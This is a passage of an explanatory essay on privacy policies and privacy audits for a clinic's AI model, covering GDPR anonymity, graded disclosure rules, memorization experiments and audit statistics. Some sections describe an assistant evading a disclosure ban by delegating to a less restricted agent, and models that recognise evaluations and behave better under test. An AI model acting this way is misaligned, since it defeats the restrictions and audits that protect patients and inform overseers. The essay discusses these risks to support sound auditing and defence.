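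Neither company publishes a table that assigns grades to types of information. That may be sensible for a general chatbot, because a list would have the same problems as Article 9. But without one, outsiders can test little beyond individual examples, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

### When the law treats a model as anonymous

A developer's rules for a model's behaviour can't determine whether the model itself contains personal data, which matters under European law. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addressed this in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training collection directly from the model. The likelihood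 that someone could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant.

The assessment has to cover all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. It also depends on who can access the model, since a model on the open internet faces more attackers than one that only a company's staff can use. If a model fails the test, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the collection it was trained on.

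The Board set no number for "insignificant", but generation probability helps in judging it. Suppose a prompt about one patient has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making the clinic's model produce her diagnosis. An ordinary user will almost certainly never see it, but someone who automates the attempts will probably see it within minutes. If the model's weights are public, such an attack is clearly a means that somebody might reasonably use. If the clinic limits each user to 50 questions a day, the same probability might well count as insignificant.

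A binary verdict is reasonable even though the evidence comes in degrees, because somebody has to know whether the GDPR applies. But the verdict covers the whole model, so a model that retains one person's medical history fails in the same way as one that retains a million phone numbers. A regulator or the developer has to grade such cases afterwards, when deciding what to do about them.

The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would change the GDPR's definition of personal data. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that has no means reasonably likely to identify the person, even if another organisation could. The same model might then contain personal data for the clinic that trained it but not for a company that rents it. The proposal would also state that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest, which is one of the GDPR's legal grounds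 for using personal data.

The Board and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject the new definition. The member states and the European Parliament still have to negotiate a final text, so a clinic that writes its policy today has to follow the current GDPR.

### The case for plain rules

Many people who write such policies would prefer a short list of prohibitions, and they have good reasons. Patients can learn the list and know in advance what the assistant will do. OpenAI gave a similar reason for including default instructions in the 2025 Model Spec. A model could in theory derive its behaviour from general principles, but doing so afresh in each conversation would make it less predictable.

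A graded policy also gives manipulators more to work with, because callers can falsely claim any circumstance that lowers a grade. Suppose the clinic's assistant disclosed people's medication to anyone who claimed to be an emergency doctor, and only 1 caller in 1,000 was lying. If disclosure requires 95% confidence that the caller is a doctor, 99.9% is comfortably enough. But once word spreads that the claim works, more people will make it. When there are 53 liars for every 999 real doctors, the probability falls below 95% and the policy is wrong, even though its wording is the same. The designer therefore has to set grades for the callers the policy will attract.

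Plain rules also take less work to maintain and make it easier to hold a clinic accountable. Under a graded policy, someone has to define each level, train staff in it, test the model on it and settle disputes about borderline cases. A patient can point to the breach when an assistant breaks a flat prohibition, but when it misjudges a grade, the clinic can always reply that the judgement was reasonable. Diamantis expects companies to gain the same advantage from contextual standards in court.

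However, withholding too much harms people who need an answer. In the form-filling tests, the assistants held back most of the health information that the forms needed. In one breakdown by type of data, an assistant with a simple yes-or-no check leaked no health information, but filled in only 30% of the health fields it should have filled. It filled in 100% of the education fields it should have. Both results come from 2024 models, and the health figure rests on few cases. Still, a clinic's assistant that left 70% of the necessary medical fields blank would be close to useless.

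Plain rules can also block or allow the wrong requests. A ban on disclosing diagnoses keeps the emergency doctor from learning one, but it lets a colleague find out about Ines's appointments and travel plans. Callers can still manipulate the system by asking a question the list doesn't cover, which is easier if the list is published.

Supporters of graded and binary policies disagree less about values than about how well a system can judge who is asking and why. If an assistant could do this reliably, a graded policy would withhold less than a binary one without leaking more, but if it is easily fooled, each added exception gives people another way to get information they shouldn't have.

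### Fixed lines above, grades below

Most of the published policies put a few prohibitions above a set of adjustable rules. The formula H / (H + B), which sets the threshold for a disclosure from its possible harm H and benefit B, can help a policy writer decide where to put the boundary between them.

| Harm compared with benefit | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 19 times | 95% |
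| 99 times | 99% |
| 10,000 times | 99.99% |

If the assistant's estimates are typically off by a percentage point, it can handle the 95% case reasonably well but can't distinguish 99.99% from 99%, so a graded rule for the last row would rely on precision the assistant doesn't have. A fixed rule is better when a decision needs more certainty than the system can achieve. One example is the address of a patient hiding from a violent partner, because a mistake could kill her and the benefit of an instant answer from software is small. As identity checks improve, some items could move from fixed rules to graded ones.

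The form-filling study supports this arrangement. Its raters mostly agreed about highly sensitive items such as pregnancy and sexual orientation. They disagreed more about the number of someone's children, where it wasn't clear whether the form needed it, and about credit history, which the researchers think is more sensitive in some cultures than in others. A single rule for highly sensitive items therefore offends few people, and flexibility is more useful for moderately sensitive ones.

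The study also suggests how to enforce a fixed line. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues asked assistants for a person's social security and credit card numbers on forms that didn't need them. One assistant, instructed in its prompt to protect privacy while filling in the form, disclosed the numbers every time. The leak rate was between 0% and 6% when a separate check first decided which fields should be filled and hid the others from the part that wrote the answers. A prompt instruction alone is therefore a weak safeguard. The clinic would do better to keep grade 5 items out of the assistant's reach altogether, so that it can't reveal them.

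Delegation can undo this protection. An assistant that is not allowed to disclose an address could ask another agent with wider permissions to send it. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's new Model Spec adds a rule against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. The clinic should copy this rule.

Two fixed rules may also conflict. Under the 2025 version of the Model Spec, a model should default to inaction when root-level principles conflict. This is a sound default when someone asks a chatbot for dangerous instructions, but in a clinic it can be the worst choice, because withholding information may leave an unconscious patient without the right drug. Grade 5 in the example therefore ends with a handover to a member of staff. The software may not disclose the information, but the staff member may, and is answerable for doing so. An impostor then has to persuade a person,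 who can also be fooled but can call back, take time and remember earlier calls like it.

The top grade should contain few prohibitions. If the clinic moved every diagnosis to grade 5, staff would have to answer so many routine requests that they would soon approve them without reading them. Companies and clinics are also tempted to gradually move items out of the top grade whenever a prohibition is inconvenient. The clinic can guard against both problems by letting its privacy officer adjust grades 1 to 4 based on complaints and test results, while requiring a published reason and a patient representative's consent for any change to grade 5.

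## Checking whether a graded policy is followed

The clinic with the five-grade policy has to check whether its grading program puts items in the right grade, whether the model retains too much of the highly graded material, and whether the assistant follows the grades when it answers. The checks have to be separate because, for example, an assistant that follows every grade will still give out a diagnosis that the program has wrongly put in grade 1.

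### Scoring the grades

Suppose the clinic's privacy officer grades 100 items, 20 in each grade, and three programs grade the same items. Each program matches the officer on 80 of them. One program confused neighbouring grades, while another mixed up the grades for opening hours and the address of a patient in hiding. Counting matches gives both programs the same score.

Weighted kappa can, because it makes large errors cost more than small ones:

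κ = 1 − (Σ w × observed) / (Σ w × expected)

Here "observed" is the number of items with a given pair of grades, one from the officer and one from the program, and "expected" is the number there would be if the program had assigned its grades at random. The weight w is the penalty for that pair, and it is zero when the grades match. Linear weights use the number of levels between the grades. Quadratic weights use the square of that number, so a two-level error counts four times as much as a one-level error. Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement.

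Each program in the table has swapped ten items from one grade with ten from another.

| Grades the program swapped | All errors equal | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 3 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

For the middle row with quadratic weights, 20 errors of two levels give an average penalty of 20 × 4 / 100 = 0.8. Random grading would give an average penalty of 4, so kappa is 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.8.

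Researchers disagree about the weights. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) uses quadratic weights, as do Yan and Liu for health data. *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability* (2025) prefers linear weights, citing two analyses that found them the most robust for ordered categories. Neither choice reflects harm, but the formula accepts any penalties, so the clinic could write its own table and penalize a missed grade 5 item fifty times as heavily as a misplaced phone number.

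With the standard weights, kappa does not depend on the direction of an error. A program that puts half the grade 5 items in grade 3 scores 0.89, and so does one that puts half the grade 1 items in grade 3. The first program would let the assistant give a hidden address to anyone treating the patient, while the second would make callers prove their identity to learn the opening hours. A report should therefore give two error rates beside kappa, which is why Yan and Liu count severe undergrading and false level 5 grades separately.

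Undergrading is hard to measure because high grades are rare. Yan and Liu's design extends the sample if it contains fewer than 25 confirmed items at levels 4 and 5. Even if all 25 were level 5, a program that missed one such item in nine would still get all of them right about 5% of the time. A clinic would do better to deliberately collect several hundred high-grade items and add contrastive pairs for the errors it fears most. Yan and Liu also submit the same item repeatedly and in different words, since a program that grades an item 3 one time and 5 the next can't protect it reliably.

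A high kappa shows only that the program's grades agree with the officer's. If the officer underrates how sensitive pregnancy is, a program that agrees with the officer will too, so some of the reference grades should come from patients.

### Planting invented secrets

Auditors test retention by planting invented secrets in the training data, so that they control how long the secrets are, how easy they are to guess and how often they appear. Real phone numbers and diagnoses differ in all three, so if a clinic tried to extract both, the results would be hard to compare.

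The largest public experiment of this kind is *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with one or eight billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens of English web text. Each model has two versions, a standard one trained only on the web text and another also trained on planted book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions. The researchers randomly assigned each planted text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first removed 7,540 web documents that matched the planted material, so the counts are close to exact. Together, the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller collection.

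The texts with zero copies are the control. They come from the same source as the others and differ only by a random draw, so they are a better match than newer Wikipedia articles or a later book by the same author.

When a biography appeared 16 times in the training data, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens almost always supplied a missing detail if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It did much worse when given only the person's name. It also memorized some types of detail, such as occupations and email addresses, differently from others in the same biography. Models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less from the same number of copies. The finished model had forgotten texts that the researchers planted only in the first quarter of training, but more texts were extractable when they planted them only in the last quarter than when they spread them evenly.

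These results show how an audit of a graded policy could go wrong. If a clinic planted one diagnosis early in training and twenty phone numbers late, the diagnosis would leak less whatever its grade. A better audit uses 600 fictional patients, so that ordinary training puts nobody at risk, and gives them all diagnoses of the same kind. The clinic randomly assigns 200 to training with the grade 3 protection, 200 to ordinary training and 200 to be left out. If the model then completes 40 of the unprotected diagnoses, 3 of the protected ones and 2 of the unseen ones, the protection is working. The clinic should also plant some grade 4 letters before its filter runs, to check whether the filter removes them.

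This has to happen even if the clinic trains with a strict privacy budget. Hu and colleagues found that models with the same ε can leak very different amounts.

The result of an audit can depend on which texts the auditor plants. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B on the Enron emails with 3,000 planted texts and held out 3,000 similar ones. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and counted how often it produced the next ten. They compared several kinds of planted text, including random tokens, real emails and form sentences with invented personal details. The most effective were emails written by a language model at a setting that makes unusual words more likely. These were strange enough to leave a detectable trace but normal enough for the model to learn. In some tests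 with differential privacy, only these emails showed significant leakage, so an auditor who had planted only form sentences would have passed those models.

Mitchell and colleagues also had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 new emails and trained a second model on them. The second model still showed detectable traces of the original planted texts, though fewer than the first. A clinic that keeps its model private and shares only machine-written letters would therefore need to audit the letters too. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that low measured leakage is necessary, but often not enough, to call a model private.

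An audit also fails if the developer can spot the planted items. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026), which studies models trained on DNA, points out that a data holder could filter out sequences that look artificial before training. An independent auditor should therefore write the planted letters in the clinic's own style and withhold the list from the developer until training is over.

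### Scoring every training example

Planted letters show how a procedure treats letters like them, but not which real patients are most exposed. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, propose a score that the training program computes for every real training example as it runs.

At each step, an example asks for a change g to the weights. The score measures how far that change differs from the ones that the other examples in the batch ask for:

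GNQ = gᵀ S⁻¹ g, where S = Σ g_k g_kᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the other examples, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Suppose a model has two weights, λ is 1, and two other examples would change the weights by (3, 0) and (4, 0). An example that would change them by (3, 0) scores 9/26, or about 0.35, because the other examples change the same weight in the same direction. An example that would change them by (0, 3) scores 9. The two changes are equally large, but only the second would affect a weight that no other example in the batch changes.

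Abdelghafar and colleagues prove an upper limit, in bits, on how much information a finished model holds about whether an example was in its training data. The limit rises with the example's total score. The proof assumes that the random variation between batches follows a normal distribution, which is only approximately true, so the limit is weaker than a differential privacy guarantee.

For GPT-2, with 124 million weights, S would have about 15 quadrillion entries. The researchers rearrange the algebra so that the program needs only a table comparing each pair of examples in a batch, which was 16 by 16 in their test. A training step then took 0.59 seconds instead of 0.53.

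To test the score, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on 200 well-known facts and 200 absurd claims, such as one about a squirrel that lives on moonlight. They then gave the model the first 12 tokens of a sentence and checked whether it finished the sentence exactly. It finished all 20 of the sentences with the highest scores, but only 7 of the 20 selected using a rival measure, which compares models trained with and without each sentence. It finished 5 and 9 sentences in two random sets of 20.

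The score predicts extraction less well in ordinary text. With a GPT-2 model trained on news articles, the group with the highest scores was extractable about 70% of the time and the next group almost 90%. All of these results come from models far smaller than current ones. Well-known facts also get low scores by design, because the model would have learned them without any one example. So the score measures what an example added to the model, which can be much less than what the model can reveal.

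The clinic could use the scores to find letters in grades 1 and 2 that influenced the model unusually strongly, and protect them better in the next round of training. It couldn't use them directly to check grade 3, because the proof covers ordinary training without clipping or noise and treats each example separately. A diagnosis that appears in thirty letters would get thirty scores rather than a combined one.

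### What a model holds about one person

The GDPR lets people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. A search engine can comply by removing a link, but the developer of a language model first has to find out whether the model contains the data. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) offers a way to check this.

Staufer's method compares a true fact about someone, such as "Simone de Beauvoir was born in Paris", with 100 false alternatives naming other places. It scores each version by how much more probable the sentence is with the person's name than with "this person", then subtracts the average result for scrambled versions of the name to cancel out what a name alone suggests. If the true version scores highest, the model has linked the fact to the person. Staufer tested 15 models on 200 people from the database Wikidata, half of them well known. The tests covered five facts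 about each person, including occupation and birthplace, in eleven phrasings.

Llama 3.1 8B had a memorization rate of 38.8% for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. This strict count requires the true version to come first in every phrasing. If one phrasing is enough, the rate for the well-known people rises above 80%. Luck explains little of that rate, because if the phrasings were independent, a true answer no likelier than the false ones would come first at least once in eleven tries only about 10% of the time. An asker needs only one wording that works, and Staufer suggests that the looser count may suit the law better, since the GDPR is concerned with data that someone could reasonably get at.

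Adding other true facts about the person to the prompt lowered the rates in every model. More context helped in the Hubble models, probably because it was the exact text that had surrounded the missing detail in training.

The method needs the model's probabilities, and it can only check facts that the auditor already knows. Ines Halvorsen could ask whether a model links her to epilepsy, but she would have to tell the auditor that she has it. Wikidata is also a poor fit because it covers few private individuals. They made 84% of the requests to remove links that Google received, which totaled about 47,000 a month, according to figures Staufer cites.

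If the test finds her diagnosis, erasing it is difficult. Wei and colleagues tried three methods for making a trained model forget chosen texts, but none removed them without damaging the model's memory of similar texts it was supposed to keep. For a model the size of the clinic's, retraining without her letters may be more reliable.

### How many answers to test

To test answers, the auditor sends the assistant requests it should refuse or answer vaguely, and checks whether the replies disclose more than the grade allows. But finding no leaks doesn't prove that the assistant never leaks.

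The arithmetic is the same as for extraction attempts. After n independent trials without a leak, the upper limit on the leak rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence. An auditor therefore needs about 300 trials without a leak to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

A graded policy multiplies the number of trials needed. Five grades, four settings (such as a patient's message or a call from another hospital) and six communities make 120 combinations, or cells. At 3,000 trials per cell, the audit takes 360,000 trials, or 36,000 at the looser ceiling. Reading one answer a minute, a person would need 6,000 hours for the larger audit, so a program has to do most of the judging.

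Even that is too few for some purposes. The 95% confidence level applies to each cell separately, so if all 120 had a true leak rate of 0.1%, about six would pass by chance. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note on early clinical trials, recommends allowing other confidence levels when no events occur. For 95% confidence in all 120 cells at once, each needs about 7,800 trials without a leak, or 934,000 in total.

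A rule that allows no leaks would also fail good systems. An assistant with a true rate of 0.01%, ten times better than the ceiling requires, would leak at least once in 3,000 trials about 26% of the time. Across 120 cells, it would fail about 31. Longer tests can allow a few leaks:

| Leaks allowed | Trials to show a rate below 1% | Trials to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
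| 1 | 474 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

The auditor has to choose a row before starting, because an auditor who adds trials after every leak until the assistant passes will pass assistants that should fail.

The trials must also be independent, so 3,000 replies to one question don't count as 3,000 tests of the policy. Xiao and colleagues found that nearly all the variation in their results came from differences between scenarios. If so, ten replies to each of 300 scenarios give little more information than 300 independent trials.

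The accuracy of the judging program matters as much as the number of trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thorough the detection was whenever a study reports no harm. If the judging program misses one leak in five, the auditor needs 3,750 clean trials instead of 3,000. A program that counts only complete values, as the judge in CIMemories did, will miss all the partial disclosures that a graded policy is meant to control.

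Grading the audit too can reduce the number of trials. Grade 1 has nothing to leak, so it needs no leak trials. The assistant should have no access to grade 5 items, so the auditor can check permissions instead of answers. With leak-rate ceilings of 1%, 0.3% and 0.1% for grades 2, 3 and 4, each of the 24 combinations of setting and community needs 300, 1,000 and 3,000 clean trials respectively, for a total of 103,200. Over-withholding needs a separate test with legitimate requests, but a looser ceiling is enough for most grades. Showing that the assistant wrongly refuses fewer than 5% of these requests takes about 60 clean trials per cell.

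### What pooling hides

Auditors can also use fewer trials by merging cells across the six communities. This leaves 20 cells and 60,000 trials, with 500 trials for each community in each cell. A clean result then shows that the average leak rate over the six communities is below 0.1%. One community could still have a rate of almost 0.6% if the other five had none.

Sampling in proportion to real use makes this worse. A community that sends 1% of the requests would get 30 of the 3,000 trials, and 30 trials without a leak are compatible with a leak rate of nearly 10%. The model often knows least about the norms of small communities, so leaks are more likely there.

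It makes more sense to merge settings or grades that the software handles the same way and keep communities separate. The auditor could also run a small first round at the 1% ceiling in every cell, then spend the remaining trials on cells with leaks and those where a leak would do the most harm.

### What outsiders can check

A journalist or patients' group usually has only the assistant's answers. One reply that reveals someone's diagnosis to a stranger is enough to prove a violation. But the answers can't prove compliance, because an outsider doesn't know the grades, can't see which filters sit between the model and the reply, and may be testing a version that the company will soon replace.

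Retention is harder still to check from outside. Gradient Uniqueness requires control of the training program, and planted letters require the developer's cooperation. Staufer notes that an outsider can reconstruct a commercial model's probabilities from large numbers of queries, if the company leaves the necessary settings open. An outsider could also publish invented facts on a website and ask later models about them, but a few copies would probably have no visible effect. Wei and colleagues tested methods for telling whether a text was in the training data of their largest model. Given two invented biographies, only one of which the model had seen, guessing would identify the seen one 50% of the time. The best method did so 57% of the time after one copy, 69% after four and 90% after sixteen.

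Even a positive result has to be compared with results on similar texts that the model was not trained on. To claim a false-positive rate of 0.1% with the test that Cooper and colleagues use, an auditor needs at least 999 such texts.

Outside audits work best when auditors have some internal access. A regulator could require the developer to train on a sealed set of planted records and to provide a copy of the deployed system that keeps no logs.

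### When the test material leaks

Repeated audits need a copy that records nothing because an assistant's provider may store the test questions and train on them. Anyone who publishes the questions also puts them on the open web, where the next data collection can pick them up. Wei and colleagues planted questions and answers from public tests in training data. On three of the tests, models trained on 100 billion tokens did better after a single copy of a question and its answer. The gain didn't carry over to new questions. On one test of reasoning about pronouns, models did worse on planted questions in a new format than on questions they had never seen.

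An assistant could pass last year's privacy audit because it had learned the approved replies, but still disclose private information when a caller phrases the request differently. Auditors can check for this by keeping part of the test secret, writing new scenarios each round, and comparing results on old and new ones. If the assistant discloses more on the new scenarios, it has probably been trained on the old ones. All the people in the scenarios should be fictional, because a test containing real diagnoses would reveal them if it leaked.

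Publishing methods carries a similar risk. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) studies how the design of planted secrets changes the memorization that an audit measures, and acknowledges that its findings could also help someone extract training data.

### When a model recognizes the test

The sample sizes are adequate only if the assistant behaves in the test as it does in use. It may behave differently if it recognizes the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in all the models it examined, the internal state at some layers distinguished evaluations from ordinary use. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model. The model had mentioned so often that it might be in a test that the results were unreliable. Larger models seem to recognize tests more often, so the problem is likely to grow.

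Suppose the clinic's assistant recognizes three out of four test requests and never leaks on those. Then only 750 of the 3,000 clean trials are evidence about ordinary use, and the upper limit on the leak rate is 0.4% instead of 0.1%. The auditor can't make this correction without knowing how often the assistant recognized the test, and a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

A tidy dilemma about a famous-sounding fictional patient is easier to recognize as a test than a misspelled question about parking that turns to a patient's medication halfway through. To make tests more realistic, auditors can copy the length, mistakes and timing of real messages and mix test requests into normal traffic. They can also compare the leak rate in tests with the rate in a random sample of real conversations, which is the only direct check on ordinary use. Reviewers of that sample will see real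 patients' illnesses, so the clinic's policy has to cover the reviewers and set specific limits on what they may see.
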